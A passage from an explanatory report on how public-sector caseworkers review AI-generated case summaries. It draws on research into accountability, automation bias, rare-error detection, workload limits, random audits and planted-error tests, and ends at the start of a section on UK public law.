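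Ruth could have something similar if part of her work had known answers. Each month, her department might give her a summary with planted errors, then show her which ones she missed. She would be accountable for outcomes on these test summaries and for her process on real cases.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when the tasks were simple and each clue could be assessed separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others.

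Ruth's work includes both types. Comparing a date with page 31 is simple because the answer doesn't depend on anything else in the file. Deciding whether Yusuf is credible isn't simple, because Ruth has to weigh each detail against everything else he said. For example, he may have left the second detention out of his screening interview because he invented it later, because he was exhausted, or because the official asked only for a brief account. The experiments therefore give more reason to hold her accountable for the steps of a source check than to expect that writing out her reasoning will improve her judgement of credibility.

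How staff interpret the arrangement may also matter. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the experimental research, criticises psychologists for neglecting what people infer from accountability about how their evaluators see them. It notes that in political debates, people tend to want those they distrust held strictly accountable for results and those they trust held accountable for process. Ruth could find a log of opened pages insulting if her manager uses it to catch her out, or protective if her manager uses it to defend her when a summary turns out to be wrong.

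### When the scores were wrong at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence from real casework comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a statistical tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. Workers used the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

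The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown workers scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where the law or an open investigation had already settled the decision.

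Workers took the tool into account. They sent about 45% of referrals for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Of the cases that should have carried the mandatory mark, they investigated 58% before the tool and 71% afterwards.

Workers did not follow the score blindly either. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The investigations largely supported their choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored referrals they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

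Workers were less successful when the fault exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of the investigations in mistakenly marked cases may still have been justified by something in the call. Still, the pattern was much weaker than for scores that were too low, and it appeared only at the top of the scale.

This is partly because workers had to convince a supervisor before leaving a marked case uninvestigated, but needed nobody's permission to investigate one. If a public body makes Ruth explain every line she deletes from a summary but none that she keeps, it gives her the same incentive to accept the machine's output.

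De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why workers coped so well. Workers could still hear the call and open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a score. If it had also displayed the facts behind the score, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted that summary and stopped opening the records.

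An AI summary is such a digest, so the hotline is an encouraging example for scores but a weaker one for generated text. Ruth could mistake the summary for Yusuf's own account, but no one would mistake a score of 6 for an account of what the caller said. The advantage of experience may also fade. Ruth read transcripts for years without a summary, but someone who joined her team after April 2026 may never have done so. Most of the wrong scores in Allegheny were also close to the right ones, so the fault was a fairly mild test of workers' judgement.

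This study didn't vary accountability, so it can't show that accountability caused the good results. It does show that trained staff with access to the original information can sometimes correct a machine without knowing it is faulty.

### Telling suspicion from skill

If reviewers catch more errors after a department announces that it will hold them accountable, they may have become better at recognising errors, or they may be questioning more of everything, including correct material. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish between these explanations.

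It needs two figures. The hit rate H is the share of wrong statements that a reviewer questions. The false alarm rate F is the share of correct statements that she questions. From these come two measures:

Sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 0.50, about 0.84 for 0.80 and about −0.84 for 0.20. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong statements from right ones, and it is zero if she questions both equally often. The criterion reflects how readily she questions any statement. It is zero if she accepts wrong statements at the same rate as she questions right ones, and it falls below zero as she becomes more suspicious.

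Suppose Ruth reviews 100 statements, 10 of which are wrong. The second column of figures shows what happens if accountability makes her more suspicious, and the third shows what happens if it improves her skill.

| | Before | More suspicious | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
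| Wrong statements questioned (of 10) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Correct statements questioned (of 90) | 18 | 31 | 9 |

A report that counted only the errors caught would show the same improvement, from 8 to 9, in both cases. But d′, which measures how well Ruth tells errors from correct statements, barely changes when she becomes more suspicious, because she catches one more error but also questions 13 more correct statements.

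The extra look-ups may still be worthwhile. If the summary has page references and each look-up takes a minute, 13 extra look-ups add 13 minutes per 100 statements, or about two minutes for a summary of 15 statements. That is a small part of the time a summary saves, and Yusuf could lose his appeal because of a missed error.

This trade-off is a bad one if Ruth deletes what she doubts instead of looking it up. Each correct statement she deletes becomes an omission, and she would delete 31 instead of 18. An anxious reviewer could therefore produce a summary with fewer false statements but also less of what Yusuf said.

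Opening the transcript can raise d′, Ruth's ability to tell good from bad, because it gives her new evidence. Rereading the summary more closely mostly makes her more suspicious. Accountability therefore improves d′ only if it leads her to check the transcript. Neither d′ nor a measure of her suspicion covers omissions, so a department would have to measure coverage separately.

### What experiments with generated text add

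The students' aid announced one event at a time, and the hotline tool produced a number. A language model produces paragraphs that can include explanations and arguments for its answers, so the older results don't necessarily apply to it. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with generated text in which participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered hard questions with help from a GPT-4 model that got 75% of them right. Everyone could discuss the question with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, a standard way to counter confirmation bias. Reading those arguments made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

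This can easily happen when a tool is usually right. If reading both sides raised accuracy by nine percentage points on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, a loss of only three points on the other three-quarters would cancel the gain. These figures are invented, but any department that trains its reviewers to be sceptical faces the same risk. The more accurate the tool, the smaller the loss on correct statements needed to cancel the gain.

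In the second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for process accountability, because a manager who saw the research in a log might reasonably give people credit for it, even when it had made them surer of a false answer.

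Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than people alone or the model alone. They concluded that participants had probably succeeded in part by relying on their own answers when they had knowledge the model lacked, and deferring to it otherwise. The gain from this strategy shrinks as models' knowledge grows. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly.

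Ruth is in a better position than those participants, who mostly lacked expertise in the questions. She knows asylum law and can use the transcript to check most of what the summary should contain. The experiments used a model from 2023 and tested people who deferred to it because they knew less than it did. Their results are more relevant to a caseworker who asks a policy search tool about a country she knows little about.

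Other recent work looks at whether reviewers feel their checking matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used their combined feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface.

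Faas and colleagues argue that no change to the screen can solve this if reviewers never see what their corrections achieve. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show that uncertainty made anyone check less. But if feeling accountable made the pilots verify more, a department has reason to worry about anything that weakens that feeling. Ruth deletes the line about the protest march and hears nothing more. If the tool owner wrote back that 12 colleagues had deleted similar lines and that he had changed the prompt, she would know that somebody had used her correction.

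### The case against relying on blame

Accountability can make people protect themselves instead of the person whose case it is. In *Do the Right Thing*, researchers asked staff at several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. The researchers concluded that these professionals behaved quite differently from what laboratory studies had suggested.

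If Ruth's manager admires the summary tool, accountability to him could increase automation bias. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, considers this risk for business managers, who may follow an algorithm because they expect the people who judge them to value its advice. A mistake Ruth makes by following the tool looks like the tool's fault, while she alone is to blame if she overrides it wrongly.

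She may also favour checks that are easy to prove, such as comparing 15 dates, over spending an hour thinking about what is missing, which leaves almost no record. She also answers to her manager, quality assessors, the appeal judge and Yusuf's lawyer. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability to so many parties can cause "analysis paralysis", though he was talking about the United States government and did not think paralysis was the main danger at the time.

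The more serious worry is that staff will conceal mistakes. If Ruth discovers in June that the summary she approved in May left out the broken wrist, reporting it would help Yusuf and alert the tool owner, but it would also put her own mistake on record. Staff at West Midlands Police did not at first disclose that they had used Copilot. The public evidence does not establish that they feared blame, though that is an obvious explanation. Such fear will be stronger if staff expect to be blamed for faults they could not prevent.

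Removing accountability doesn't reveal these faults. If nobody asks Ruth how she checked the summary, she has no need to hide anything, but the omission stays in the file. Defensive behaviour is also partly a response to the questions managers ask. A manager can ask about lines Ruth kept as often as lines she deleted, choose the cases at random, and tell her in advance that he will. He can accept an honest "omissions not checked" as a proper entry, and discipline only people who claim checks they did not make.

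That answers most of the objection, at least in principle. It deals least well with concealment, because staff will not believe they can safely report a mistake until they have seen colleagues do so. A single disciplinary case over an honest error could undo a good policy.

It is still an open question whether this kind of accountability would make caseworkers better at checking AI summaries. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed an experiment that comes close to testing this in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*. It repeats their earlier study, but some randomly chosen participants are told before they decide that they will be accountable, to see whether this reduces selective adherence. The abstract gives no results.

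A large department could run its own version by telling a random half of its caseworkers that somebody will ask how they checked certain summaries. Both halves would get the same summaries, with planted errors and missing facts, and the department would record false alarms as well as the problems they caught. The test would take each participant perhaps an afternoon.

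## How workload affects the quality of review

Ruth may want to check every summary properly, and know that somebody will ask how she did it, but still run out of time. When she is busy, the source check is the easiest part of her job to shorten, because her manager will notice a missing decision letter but probably won't notice that she skipped the last 20 pages of a transcript.

A heavy workload can weaken review because reviewers have less time for each case, divide their attention between tasks, may lose concentration, and tend to overlook errors that rarely occur. Most of the evidence comes from research on cockpits, X-ray images and patent offices, though a few recent studies involve people reviewing AI-generated text.

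### Less time for each case

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the basic constraint as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Reviewers have to skip or rush some items when V × L exceeds C, where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs for one item at the required depth, and C is the total time that reviewers have. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. L is hard to measure in casework, because a thorough check can turn into a quick one without anyone deciding it should.

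Patent examination suggests how time pressure affects review. Some promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. According to research that Naito cites, examiners then search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because they had just earned a promotion. Their mistakes lean towards approval, presumably because a rejection takes more work to justify. Ruth is in a similar position, since she can leave a line in the summary without doing anything but has to find the right passage before she can correct it.

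In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI model had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for mistakes the AI was likely to make or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions and designs, so they don't establish which approach catches the most errors.

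People who use AI in their own work describe similar choices. Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI output less when they were short of time or when the stakes seemed low. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", one said. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. If a manager asks Ruth whether she checked less carefully last week, she may therefore give an honest but wrong answer because she hasn't noticed that she did.

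### Divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether other tasks make people worse at monitoring an automated system. Forty people each did four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, and also had to catch system malfunctions that an automated routine missed.

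The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and variation in the routine's reliability no longer made a difference.

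So the participants could monitor the system well, but not when they also had to fly. An AI summary tool is closer to the constant routine, because its quality usually changes only when somebody updates it. Ruth checks its output between phone calls and emails. She has an advantage over the participants because a summary stays on the screen until she comes back to it, while a malfunction on a gauge may pass before anyone looks up. An interruption is more likely to make her lose track of which statements she has already compared.

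### Concentration over a long day

There is less evidence than one might expect that Ruth's sixth summary of the day gets a worse check than her first. The participants on the flight simulator got worse after 20 minutes only when they had several tasks at once.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of a different reading task, found no decline. Judges compared pairs of texts and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the text from the control group in 45.9% of early pairs, 45.7% of middle pairs and 46.0% of late pairs. But a quarter of their responses took less than 11 seconds, so the task was much lighter than comparing a summary with a 50-page transcript.

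A public body could check its own records for a decline in review quality over the day by comparing the errors reviewers catch at 10 in the morning with those they catch at 4 in the afternoon. Until somebody does this, rules about breaks are based more on common sense than on data about casework.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

There is much better evidence that people miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, similar to airport scans of bags. They missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones. Training does not remove the problem, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect among new airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

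A hospital experiment is more convincing because it took place during ordinary work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the images the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where the share showing cancer was 50%.

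| | Cancer in about 1% of images | Cancer in 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy images wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in their daily work were found by all six readers in the later session. That session lasted about three hours, so a long sitting did not prevent them from doing well. The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should try harder when they believe the patients are real, which would have produced the opposite result.

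The signal detection measures introduced for Ruth's checking help explain the change. The criterion c falls from 0.16 in the first column to −0.28 in the second, so the radiologists were more willing to report cancer when it was common. Their d′ also rises, from about 1.4 to 1.8, though the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and a sample of 50 cancers is small. People mostly seem to demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely see.

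Whether a reviewer catches an error may depend on how rare that particular kind of error is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 5% of summaries contain an error, Ruth will see errors often enough to keep looking for them, but she may still see an invented reference to suicidal thoughts only once in several years.

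Better tools make errors rarer, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. Even so, fewer errors may get through overall. Suppose a supplier reduces the proportion of faulty summaries from 10% to 1%, and reviewers go from missing 12% of the errors to missing 30%. Missed errors would fall from 1.2% of summaries to 0.3%, a fourfold reduction, even though the tool's errors fell tenfold.

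All these experiments used pictures of things that were there to be seen, so they can't show how often people miss an omission.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

The closest recent studies are of doctors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

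The experiment shows that experienced professionals can read a faulty text in their own field and approve it. More than a fifth of the drafts had errors, so the rarity of errors can't explain this result. The experiment didn't vary the doctors' workload, so it can't show whether they would have caught more errors with extra time.

Other results are much better. *For the record*, a review of research on AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Errors are probably easier to find when clinicians check notes of their own consultations, because they may remember what the patient said, as Daniel could on the day of the interview. Even so, the paper reports that omissions were particularly difficult to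 spot.

### Time saved and time to check

In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers took about 49 minutes to review a transcript with a summary and 72 minutes without one. If a 50-page transcript like Yusuf's takes 72 minutes to review, the 23 minutes saved is the time it takes to read about 16 pages. A caseworker who reads the summary and still reads all 50 pages as carefully as before may save no time. If caseworkers in the pilot saved time by skipping pages, they were also less likely to find what the summary left out.

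In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving the errors in. The second analyst appears to save 28 more minutes, but Lijo argues that he has only taken that time from whoever eventually discovers the errors.

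Checking also limits how much time a tool can save, however fast the tool becomes. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and a person spends P minutes giving the AI instructions, W minutes waiting and K minutes checking, the work can go at most H ÷ (P + W + K) times faster. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. When Lijo applied this formula to GDPval's own figures, review time alone limited GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times. The GDPval paper, which also counts the work that experts had to redo, gives a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times.

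AI tools can also give staff text to review that did not exist before. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and the replies to unanswered messages added to what they had to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

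Programmers face the same imbalance, because AI reduces the effort of writing code but not necessarily of reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Trusting a tool too much makes the apparent saving larger. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is:

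s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

In one example, an error that is there takes an average of five minutes (κ) to find, and missing it adds ten hours of work later. A worker who believes that the tool makes a tenth of the errors it really makes will finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the later work from missed errors makes the task 33.5 minutes longer overall. If she overestimates the error rate by the same factor, she loses only about seven minutes. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that each draft has at most one error that matters.

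Lijo tested how the expected error rate affects checking, using an AI reviewer and AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond differently. Still, a department that tells its staff a tool is "highly accurate" without measuring its accuracy may be encouraging them to work faster and less carefully.

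The model also suggests that a more accurate tool may not produce better files. As errors become rarer, a worker who spends only as much time checking as is worthwhile will check less, and the same share of faulty work gets past her until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Making errors quicker to find does improve the files. Page references in the summary could therefore improve Ruth's files more than a modestly better language model would.

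The quality of review also depends on how the time a tool saves is used. If managers filled all of it with more transcripts, a caseworker who spent 49 minutes on each instead of 72 would review 47% more of them. She would have more summaries to check and no more time for checking than before.

### A month at the Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service handles about 1,200 referrals a month with 16 triage caseworkers, or 75 each. If 5% of its AI summaries had a material error, there would be 60 faulty summaries a month. The 5% figure is invented, and the true rate could be much lower or higher.

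Assume also that careful review takes 36 minutes per referral and catches 90% of the errors. A hurried eight-minute review would then catch 40% of them under Lijo's search formula.

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per referral | 36 | 8 |
| Hours per month for the whole team | 720 | 160 |
| Errors caught (of 60) | 54 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 36 |
| Share of approved files with a missed error | 0.5% | 3% |

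Both catch rates are plausible. Human review removed almost nine-tenths of the significant errors in the speech recognition notes, while only a quarter to a third of the doctors in Biro's simulation dealt adequately with the errors in their drafts.

Careful review takes the team 560 more hours and catches 30 more errors, which is nearly 19 hours per additional error. Reviewers find fewer errors in the later minutes than in the early ones because they have already found those that are quick to find. By the 36th minute, the team would need about 52 more hours to catch one more error.

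A small increase in workload can cause reviewers to miss many more errors. Suppose each caseworker has 120 hours a month for triage, which allows 96 minutes per referral. If everything except the source check takes 60 minutes, 36 minutes are left for the check. If referrals then rise by 10%, to 1,320, there are only 87 minutes for each. If the other work still takes 60, reviewers have 27 minutes for the check and catch about 83% of errors. There would be 66 faulty summaries instead of 60, and reviewers would miss between 11 and 12 of them instead of six, almost twice as many.

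In practice, some of the extra work would wait in a queue, and staff might also shorten other tasks. But they have to make a decision on every referral before it leaves the team, and they can easily do that without a proper check.

### Choosing what to check in full

When there isn't enough time for everything, the usual advice is to give full checks to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the barring team has 320 hours a month for source checks. It could spend 16 minutes on each of the 1,200 referrals. Or it could spend 36 minutes on 300 high-stakes referrals, which leaves just over nine minutes for each of the others. If errors are equally common in both groups, the search formula gives these results:

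| Errors missed per month | Same time for all | Full checks for high-stakes cases |
|---|---|---|
| In 300 high-stakes referrals | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| In 900 other referrals | 16.2 | 24.8 |
| Total | 21.6 | 26.3 |

The team misses more errors in total when it concentrates on high-stakes cases, because it takes time away from checks that were still finding errors quickly. In this example, the choice is worthwhile if an error in a high-stakes case does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. That is plausible for an error that could leave a dangerous person in a school, but a public body should know that it is accepting more missed errors overall.

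The team also needs to choose the high-stakes cases without relying on the AI summary. If the summary leaves out the swimming club's complaint, the teaching assistant's case will look minor and get the nine-minute check. The team could sort referrals by the original form, the person's type of work and the number of documents. It could also fully check any case it is about to close, because nobody may look at the file again.

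Having reviewers check only what software flags is riskier. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated how many US jurisdictions could reduce errors in food benefits to a target level. When the AI caught fewer of the errors it could detect than the main simulation assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 by combining this with ordinary review. Even when the AI caught every error it could detect, only 21 reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, because some types of error could be found only through ordinary review.

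The same simulation allowed for human mistakes, and failed corrections still used up review time. When simulated reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged to them instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review and 24 with combined review. All these numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they show how parts of the simulated process interact and don't predict what any state would achieve.

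AI checkers could still take over some of the comparing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study can't show how much time reviewers would lose checking correct statements that had been flagged as errors. If the pattern held for case summaries, it would make sense for software to compare statements with the transcript and for caseworkers to spend their limited time looking for missing facts.

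### What a random sample can reveal

To estimate how many errors remain in cases that weren't fully checked, someone has to compare a random sample of approved files with their original sources. Full checks of selected cases don't provide that estimate.

If a proportion p of approved files contain an error, the chance that a random sample of n files contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. Hurried review left errors in 3% of the barring team's files. A manager who checked a random sample of 50 files each month would find no errors in about 22% of months (0.97^50), even though the team was missing 36 errors a month.

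If all n files in a sample are free of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For large samples, this is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Files sampled | Chance of finding no errors if 3% have one | Chance of finding no errors if 0.5% have one | Highest plausible error rate after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 78% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 61% | 3.0% |
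| 300 | 0.01% | 22% | 1.0% |

Finding no errors in 50 files is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are careful. Ruling out an error rate above about 1% would take 300 files without an error. A team that audited 50 files a month would need six months to reach 300, and would have to start again if the model or the prompt changed. Even a careful team would usually have at least one error in 300 files, so a manager who demands error-free samples will punish good teams too.

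These calculations assume that the auditor finds every error, including omissions, so auditors need enough time to read the original source before the summary.

A public body can also use random samples to find out when less checking would be safe. In Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile once the tool's error rate falls below about 0.85%. To establish that, the body would have to audit 352 drafts on the same kind of task and find no errors, and it couldn't rely on a supplier's benchmark score instead.

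### Planted errors

A sample of approved files shows which errors reviewers missed, but not how well they catch errors. The files may be clean because reviewers check well or because the tool made few mistakes that month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in AI output to see whether people catch them.

Together, the two methods can show how often the tool makes errors. Suppose the barring team's reviewers catch 40% of planted errors, and a large sample shows errors in 3% of the files they approved. If they miss 60% of real errors too, the tool must have made errors in 3% ÷ 0.6, or 5%, of its summaries. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, and someone who invents errors for a test may make them too obvious. Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate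 could be between about 36% and 81%.

Evans and colleagues proposed that hospitals use their method as a routine audit, because no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. To make the cases look real, they invented names and numbers and attached suitable records. They also blocked the cases from official interpretation, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to enter a final abnormal report. A public body would need to be at least as careful. A false statement planted in Yusuf's real file could remain there after the test and reach the judge, so test material should go only in invented or copied cases that the system prevents anyone from using.

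Planting errors is more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an attempt to reduce missed rare targets in seven ways, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only method that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

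A department could try such a burst with caseworkers, perhaps by starting the week with ten short summaries that contain several errors and giving immediate feedback. The failure of forced slowness is a reason to doubt any plan that only gives reviewers more time. Extra minutes help if Ruth uses them to read pages she would have skipped, but may do little if she spends them looking longer at a summary she already believes.

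### Protected time and limits on caseload

The flight simulator results are a good reason to separate checking from other work. In the barring example, careful checks take each caseworker 45 hours a month, or a little over two hours per working day. A manager could reserve two hours each morning in which nobody has to answer the phone. A team that already has time for the checks can do this without delaying other work, but an overloaded team cannot.

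A caseload limit makes a shortage of review time visible. At 96 minutes per referral and 120 hours a month, the barring team's limit would be 75 referrals per caseworker, which is its current load. With two of the 16 caseworkers off sick, the team could take 1,050 referrals a month, and 150 would have to wait. In safeguarding, a delay can be as dangerous as a poor check, since the person referred may still be working with children. But the queue would appear in the monthly figures, and managers could ask for more staff or move urgent referrals to the front. If the remaining 14 caseworkers took all 1,200 referrals instead, each check would shrink to 24 minutes, and the monthly figures would not show the change.

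Counting cases is a crude way to limit workload, because one referral may have 12 pages and another 600. Naito proposes that institutions estimate the work in each submission from things they can count, such as pages and references, and limit the total. This avoids having someone read a file just to decide how long it will take to read. But the estimate can be wrong, because a short letter from a school may take longer to assess than a long printout of attendance records.

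Naito argues more broadly that hiring can't keep up when work grows by a fixed percentage every year. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. He restricts this argument to fields like patents and academic publishing, where anyone can use AI to submit more. It applies only partly to casework, because AI doesn't create more incidents for an employer to refer, though it could make each referral longer.

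A public body can also reduce the work in each check by being stricter about what reaches the reviewer. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had reviewed code. Few rejected AI-written code on principle, but they wanted contributors to limit its scope, explain it, test it and take responsibility for it afterwards. When contributors didn't, the reviewers had to do that work. By the same reasoning, the tool owner should supply page references and a list of known faults before the summaries reach Ruth, so that she and her colleagues don't each have to find those faults themselves.

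### Whether the checks use up the savings

One objection is that caseworkers who have to read transcripts in full, pass tests and wait for audits lose the time the tool was bought to save, so a department might as well let them work from the transcript alone.

The objection is correct if every case is fully checked. If checks are more selective, it depends on how much time they take. Asylum caseworkers save 23 minutes per case. Suppose that in one case in five the caseworker reads the whole transcript before opening the summary, which loses those 23 minutes and takes another five to compare the two. That adds an average of 5.6 minutes across all cases. An independent audit of 3% of cases, at 77 minutes each, adds 2.3 minutes. A monthly 49-minute test with planted errors adds about 2.5 minutes per case for someone who handles 20 cases a month. Together, these checks add a little over ten minutes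 per case, which is less than half of the time saved.

These inputs are invented, and a department with riskier cases might need full checks in half of them. Those checks alone would take 14 minutes per case. The department would then have to decide whether saving four minutes was worth the trouble of running the tool.

The checks are also needed to find out whether the saving is real. Lijo divides the time saved per case by the number of extra errors per case to get a break-even point. If the summaries save 23 minutes per case and lead to two extra material errors per 100 cases, the tool saves time overall only if each error adds less than 23 ÷ 0.02, or 1,150 minutes (about 19 hours), of later work. A contested appeal could easily take that long, counting the hours of the officials, lawyers, interpreter and judge. The calculation also leaves out the harm the error does to Yusuf, which can't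 be measured in minutes.

The two extra errors are the difference between files prepared with summaries and files prepared without them. Overworked caseworkers also skim transcripts, forget details and copy dates incorrectly when no AI is involved, so the difference could be smaller than two, or negative. A department can measure it by auditing random files of both kinds, using auditors who don't know which caseworkers had a summary. If the files with summaries contain fewer errors, the department will have good grounds to check them less.

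## What the law requires of public bodies and their staff

A department that thinks it can safely check fewer summaries also has to consider whether the law allows this. The UK has no statute on AI in casework, so judges would apply older, general rules. Public law governs how public bodies make decisions, and data protection law governs how they handle information about people. The European Union has added a law specifically on AI, and Canada and Australia have set rules for their government departments.

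### Public-law duties when the evidence is a summary

In England and Wales, a person affected by a public body's decision can ask a court to review it. The court usually asks whether the decision-maker made reasonable inquiries, considered what mattered, exercised the power herself and treated the person fairly, rather than whether the decision was right. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, points out that judges developed these principles with human decision-makers in mind and have yet to settle how they apply to AI.

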